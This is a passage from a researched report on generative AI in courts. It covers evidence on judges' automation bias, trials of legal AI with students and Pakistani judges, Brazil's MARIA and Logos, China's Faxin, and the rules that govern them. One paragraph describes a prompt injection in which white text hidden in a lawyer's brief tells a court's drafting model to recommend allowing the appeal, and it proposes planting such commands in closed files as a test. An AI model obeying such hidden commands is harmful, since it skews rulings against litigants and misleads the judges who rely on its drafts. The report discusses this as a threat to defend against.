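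The most direct evidence from judges is a small study of a risk score, not a language model. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) is based on eight American judges who used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants before trial. It reports that even judges who claimed to focus on the details of the case looked at the scores before deciding and often deferred to them. One judge mentioned having been asked to defer. Eight judges are too few to estimate how common this is, and deferring to a score is sometimes reasonable. But the study suggests that judges' own accounts of how independently they decide are unreliable.

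Research on anchoring suggests that an AI recommendation can influence even a judge who rejects it. Anchoring occurs when a number seen early pulls a later estimate towards it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies of anchoring in judges and jurors. A judge who considers a recommended sentence of 18 months too long might settle on 15, although he or she would have chosen 12 without the recommendation. Writing down a provisional sentence before opening the recommendation would reduce this risk.

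Automation bias is also easy to mismeasure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations, but people should agree often with recommendations that are usually right. A better measure is how often they agree when the recommendation is wrong, compared with how often they make the same mistake without the AI.

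### Trials of people working with legal AI

Controlled trials avoid the main weakness of the databases by also including work without errors. In the first trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). These students worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

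*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested newer tools on 127 students from two American law schools. The six assignments included writing a legal memo and analysing a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources. The researchers assigned the tools at random and graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, according to Michigan Law (2025).

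Students produced better work with AI on four of the six assignments. Productivity rose on five, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview deepened the analysis but introduced new hallucinations, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026).

The graders marked what the students handed in, so those new hallucinations had already got past a human reader. This is fair evidence against the idea that a trained person will catch whatever the model gets wrong. It also shows that changing the tool can reduce errors without any change in the reviewers. But the trial can't provide a detection rate, because the researchers did not plant errors and count how many the students removed. The students were not judges, and o1-preview is now an old model. (The vendors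 gave free access to the tools but did not fund the study.)

Lawyers who rely on AI may also lose the knowledge they need to check it. In a later trial with about 100 students, those who used AI early in an assignment understood the legal principles no worse afterwards, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. They even did better once the researchers took the AI away, though the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* also mentions risks when students used AI to revise their analysis. The trial covered only one assignment, so it can't show the effects of years of daily use.

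The largest trial with real judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first got an assistant called JudgeGPT and training on how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. JudgeGPT answers from a collection of Pakistani judgments and statutes, with footnotes. Districts with more judges in the group trained to use JudgeGPT resolved more cases, with a 6.3% increase at the median level of exposure. Appeals fell slightly.

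The fall in appeals is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the judges caught the tool's errors, because many errors never lead to an appeal. The researchers do not report hallucination rates, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

The trial's more useful result for reviewers is that judges with the specific training asked JudgeGPT fewer open-ended legal questions and more often had it improve or summarise text. A judge who asks for a clearer version of his or her own paragraph already knows what it should say and can check the result in seconds. Summaries are less safe because they can omit material. Still, it is probably easier to steer judges towards tasks they can check than to make them better at checking everything.

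### What survives in 1,000 drafts

Some arithmetic shows why human review can disappoint even when every part of it sounds good. All the rates here are assumptions, not measurements.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts and 10% of them contain one serious legal error, which makes 100 errors. The reviewer looks properly at 90% of the drafts and has enough time for 80% of those. Given time, he or she detects 70% of the errors, and then overrules the system in 90% of the cases where there is something to correct. The share of errors that the reviewer removes is

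0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.45

so 45 errors disappear and 55 survive. Other arrangements give different results:

| Arrangement | Errors that survive |
|---|---|
| No review | 100 |
| One reviewer | 55 |
| A citation lookup that removes 20 invented cases, then one reviewer | 44 |
| Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 30 |
| A system with half the error rate and no review | 50 |
| A system with half the error rate and one reviewer | 27 |

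The figure for two reviewers is optimistic, because the number could stay close to 55 if the second reviewer trusts the first, as probably happened in the extradition appeals. Under these assumptions, halving the system's error rate helps slightly more than adding a reviewer. But a lower error rate could make the reviewer less careful, since someone who finds nothing wrong in 50 drafts may skim the next one.

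Review can also add errors. If the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the 900 correct drafts, the 18 new mistakes raise the total with one reviewer from 55 to 73. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore add more errors than it removes if they can't tell correct drafts from incorrect ones.

A court could replace these guesses with its own figures by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many its reviewers remove. It should plant invented cases and misdescribed ones separately, because reviewers who catch most of the invented cases may still miss the misdescribed ones. It should also use closed files, since two federal judges have already published drafts by accident.

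## Systems that courts have built and the rules that bind them

Courts have published very little about how accurate their own AI systems are. They more often report how many drafts the software produced. Some of the best evidence on quality comes from a master's dissertation on a tool at Brazil's Supreme Court.

### MARIA, which drafts headnotes in Brazil

Brazilian courts have strong reasons to automate. They had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and the average judge closes more than 2,000 a year, according to Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*. (Their article compares Brazil, China and the United States, and has nothing to do with the Pakistani assistant of the same name.)

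The Supreme Court launched MARIA, its first generative AI tool, in December 2024. One of its main tasks is to draft headnotes, the official summaries that accompany judgments. Some of the court's judgments run to hundreds of pages, and lawyers often cite the headnote instead, so an error there can spread further than one deep in the reasoning.

For *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, Burgos (2026) interviewed an engineer responsible for MARIA. The system runs on Google's Gemini model, which the court chose mainly because Google agreed not to retain the court's data. The court has not trained the model on its own records. MARIA sends Gemini the lead opinion, some catalogue data about the case and fixed instructions that follow a national manual on headnotes. It doesn't search for other law for this task. The instructions ask for more detail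 than most justices want, because the engineers think reviewers can cut text more easily than they can add it.

Burgos had MARIA summarise 17 constitutional cases that people had summarised before the launch. He then graded the human headnotes and MARIA's uncorrected drafts on ten criteria. He rated nine of the human headnotes adequate, five partly adequate and three inadequate. He rated two of MARIA's drafts adequate, three partly adequate and twelve inadequate.

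MARIA was better than those totals suggest, because a serious fault in layout or concision was enough to make a headnote inadequate. It never reported the wrong outcome, and it fully met the criterion for stating the issues and reasons in 12 cases, one more than the human writers.

Burgos found hallucinations in only one headnote. The opinion cited several precedents without dates, and MARIA made the dates up, placing a decision from October 2024 in February 2016. But he graded some other false statements under different criteria. In one headnote, MARIA replaced the rule that the opinion set for later courts with a different one. In another, MARIA attributed to the court a rule that did not reflect the decision, and in a third it presented an argument by the government's lawyers as the court's reasoning. By the broader definition used here, at least four of the 17 headnotes contained a hallucination.

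The sample is small, and Burgos graded everything himself on forms that showed which version was MARIA's. His results are for drafts, which staff must review before publication. The results are still more useful to those reviewers than the court's own measurements, which cover response times, failed requests and text quality but not whether a headnote is legally adequate.

### Logos, which drafts decisions

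Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the country's highest court for non-constitutional federal law, launched a more ambitious tool, STJ Logos, in February 2025. It answers questions about a case file, searches past decisions and drafts new ones. The STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026) counts 261,117 decisions drafted with the tool's help by June 2026.

The court also compared the first half of 2024, before Logos, with the first half of 2026. Decisions rose by about 25% in the offices of justices who used the tool for at least a quarter of their drafts. The increase can't all be credited to Logos, because the court also brought in 350 temporary judges and 214 new staff during the president's two-year term. The report's chapter on AI gives no accuracy figures and doesn't name the underlying model or its training data.

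The justices remain responsible for the decisions, but they have little time to check them. The court's 33 justices issued 781,783 decisions in 2025, or about 95 per justice per working day. A justice who did nothing else for eight hours would have about five minutes for each. Many of these decisions are routine and staff do much of the checking, but at that pace a promise that a justice reviews every draft is weak evidence that the drafts are accurate.

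Logos is designed mainly for speed, but some justices also want uniformity. At a committee meeting recorded by the STJ (2025), one of them expected a related tool to standardise drafts and reduce inconsistencies. Each justice's office can write its own instructions for Logos, which protects the offices' independence but means that two of them could get different drafts for the same appeal. MARIA uses one set of instructions for everyone, but it still wrote different headnotes for two cases with identical opinions.

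In May 2026 the same committee discussed a threat to impartiality, according to the STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026). People had reportedly manipulated AI systems by hiding commands in documents. For example, a lawyer could tell the model to recommend allowing the appeal by adding white text to a brief, which a clerk looking at the page would not see. A court can test for this by planting such commands in closed case files and checking whether the model's drafts change.

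### Faxin and political direction

China's Supreme People's Court released a language model for its Faxin legal platform in November 2024. According to Sprick, in *AI for China's Courts*, its training data came from four collections that the court controls:

- almost 160 million published judgments
- a smaller set of cases that officials selected and edited
- a database of laws, cases and academic writing
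- an internal service that advises court staff on how to apply the law

Ferrari and colleagues put the total at 320 million entries. Neither account separates what the model learned in training from what it looks up when it answers.

The court's publishing house manages the project. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest built the system on ModelBest's MiniCPM model. Its official purposes include speeding up paperwork and making judgments more consistent, and the public can ask it for legal advice. These aims are understandable in a country where the number of cases has grown about thirtyfold since 1978 and the number of judges only threefold.

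The publisher also advertises Faxin's "value alignment" and "correct political orientation" in the same passage. A Tsinghua researcher who worked on the model has said legal AI needs values consistent with the Socialist Core Values, the state's official list. Faxin may therefore serve its stated values well, but those values include political loyalty, which can conflict with a judge's independence.

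Sprick regards Faxin as a means of extending authoritarian control over the courts. Ferrari and colleagues, citing the manuscript by Lim and Akdemir, add that when judges depart from Faxin's recommendations, this counts in their performance reviews. If so, a judge who thinks a recommendation is wrong has a personal reason to follow it. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 policy states that AI must never replace a judge in making decisions, but a judge can keep the formal power to decide and still feel this pressure. Neither article measures how often the pressure changes judges' decisions.

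Sprick describes a question from China's judicial exam that asks what does not belong to the "socialist rule of law". The correct answer is "openness and fairness", but the official doctrine includes "fairness and justice", so the question mostly tests whether candidates remember the exact slogan. This makes the example weaker than it looks, though it still shows that a model can earn marks on a legal test for knowing political doctrine.

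Sprick found no published test results for Faxin. On the LawBench benchmark, other Chinese models did well at predicting criminal sentences but much worse at citing the right articles of law and applying them. Whether Faxin has the same weakness matters because it has far more legal text than most models and an official role in the courts.

### Virginia's sentencing tool

American courts have built fewer AI systems for judges. The country's state and municipal courts, of which there are at least 15,000, have no common rules for buying or using AI. More than 50 courts are reportedly testing tools for research, document review and case management. The system with some of the best outside evidence is much older than these tools and contains no language model.

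Virginia's sentencing commission, an agency of the state's judicial branch, developed a risk assessment from records showing which past offenders were convicted again. It adds up points for facts such as age and criminal record. If the total is low enough, it recommends an alternative to prison for people convicted of certain drug and property offences. The judge may reject the recommendation. The assessment does not look up legal sources.

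Ferrari and colleagues summarise two evaluations. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that risk assessment at sentencing neither improved public safety nor reduced imprisonment, partly because judges often departed from the recommendations. Judges also followed lenient recommendations more often for white defendants than for Black ones. The second evaluation, which covered 27,357 drug cases in Virginia from 2013 to 2022, concluded that the tool reduced disparities between men and women but created a racial disparity favouring white offenders.

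Virginia protects judicial independence by letting judges depart from the tool's recommendations, but Stevenson and Doleac's result suggests that this freedom can lead to unequal treatment. Faxin's critics say it presses judges to follow every recommendation. Such pressure would reduce this source of inequality, but it would also spread any bias in the recommendations to every court.

### Rules that a court can test

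*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk AI that helps a judicial authority research, interpret or apply the law. Logos would almost certainly fall in this class if an EU court used it, while a tool that only transcribed hearings would not. The original Act applied the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so courts need to check the amended Act for the current date.

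Under these duties, a high-risk system must record events automatically, and its developer must declare its accuracy and how that was measured. People must also be able to oversee and override the system. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so a declared figure is useful only if the test behind it resembles the court's work.

UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts are advisory. They call for accuracy, auditability and human oversight, but leave each court to decide how accurate a system must be and how to measure accuracy.

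Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees every Brazilian court except the Supreme Court, set binding rules on AI in *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Ferrari, a federal judge who helped draft the resolution, and her co-authors describe its main requirements. Courts must classify AI tools by risk, register them on a national platform and periodically audit the high-risk ones. A person must review AI-generated text before it enters a decision, and judges may not ask generative AI what they should decide.

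That last rule is hard to apply to a tool that drafts decisions. If a justice tells Logos to refuse an appeal and explains why, Logos is writing up the justice's decision. If the justice only asks for a draft, Logos has to propose an outcome without being asked for one. A log of the instructions would show which had happened.

In July 2025, the Kerala High Court in India adopted a simpler policy that bars judges from using generative tools for decisions and legal reasoning but allows them for translation and administrative work if someone verifies the result. This limit is easier to enforce, but judges lose help that might have been useful.

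In the United States, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and an arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, wrote voluntary guidance together. The NCSC's *Principles & practices for AI use in courts* treats legal research and drafting opinions as moderate risks, so its risk labels are more relaxed than the EU's. But it opposes automating decisions about imprisonment, family or housing, and recommends checking all AI-generated content for accuracy.

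Courts can turn the main requirements into tests:

| Requirement | Examples of rules | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Records | EU AI Act, NCSC | Choose an old decision and recover the instructions, the model version and the first draft |
| Accuracy | EU AI Act, UNESCO | Repeat the developer's test on the court's own closed files |
| Human review | EU AI Act, CNJ | Plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers remove |
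| Registration | CNJ | Compare the registered version with the one in use |

### Is a court-owned system better aligned?

A court that owns its system can choose the sources, keep confidential files away from a vendor and refuse updates that change how the system treats litigants. These are good reasons to expect better alignment, but courts only partly control many of the systems called "court-owned". MARIA, for example, runs the Supreme Court's own instructions on Google's Gemini model. An update to Gemini could change the headnotes even if the court has not edited its instructions. Macedo, who studied the court's AI tools, counts dependence on foreign technology among the main challenges.

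The STJ says Logos does not depend on outside companies for its technology, and the court has bought servers to run AI models itself. Running a model locally protects confidential files, but it can mean using a weaker model. *JUSTICE* (2026), which drafts Chinese judgments, cannot use the most powerful commercial models because it has to work offline in real courts to keep data confidential.

Cost also limits which courts can build their own systems. The STJ approved 297.4 million reais of new technology contracts during its president's two-year term, although most of the listed contracts were for things such as security, networks and software licences. It has also trained more than 1,100 staff to use AI. A small American county court has a far smaller budget, and if it built a system and maintained it poorly, the result could easily be worse than a good commercial one.

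Outsiders can often test commercial products more easily than a court's internal system. Researchers have published errors made by LexisNexis and Westlaw tools, for example, but a court can bar outsiders from its internal system entirely. Burgos's study relied on drafts from the Supreme Court's internal test environment, and there seems to be no comparable study of Logos or Faxin.

Faxin is the strongest counterexample to the claim that court ownership of an AI system improves alignment. The Supreme People's Court controls its sources and oversees its development, and critics object to it because of that control. The court that owns a system may want different things from the judges who use it, and being independent of a vendor doesn't protect a trial judge from pressure by superiors.

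Ownership therefore makes alignment easier for a court that wants independent, accurate judging and has the money and skill to test for it. Most courts could get much of the benefit by owning the legal sources, instructions, logs and test files while renting the model. Brazil's Supreme Court already controls MARIA's instructions and source documents, so it most needs a regular test of whether the headnotes state the law correctly.
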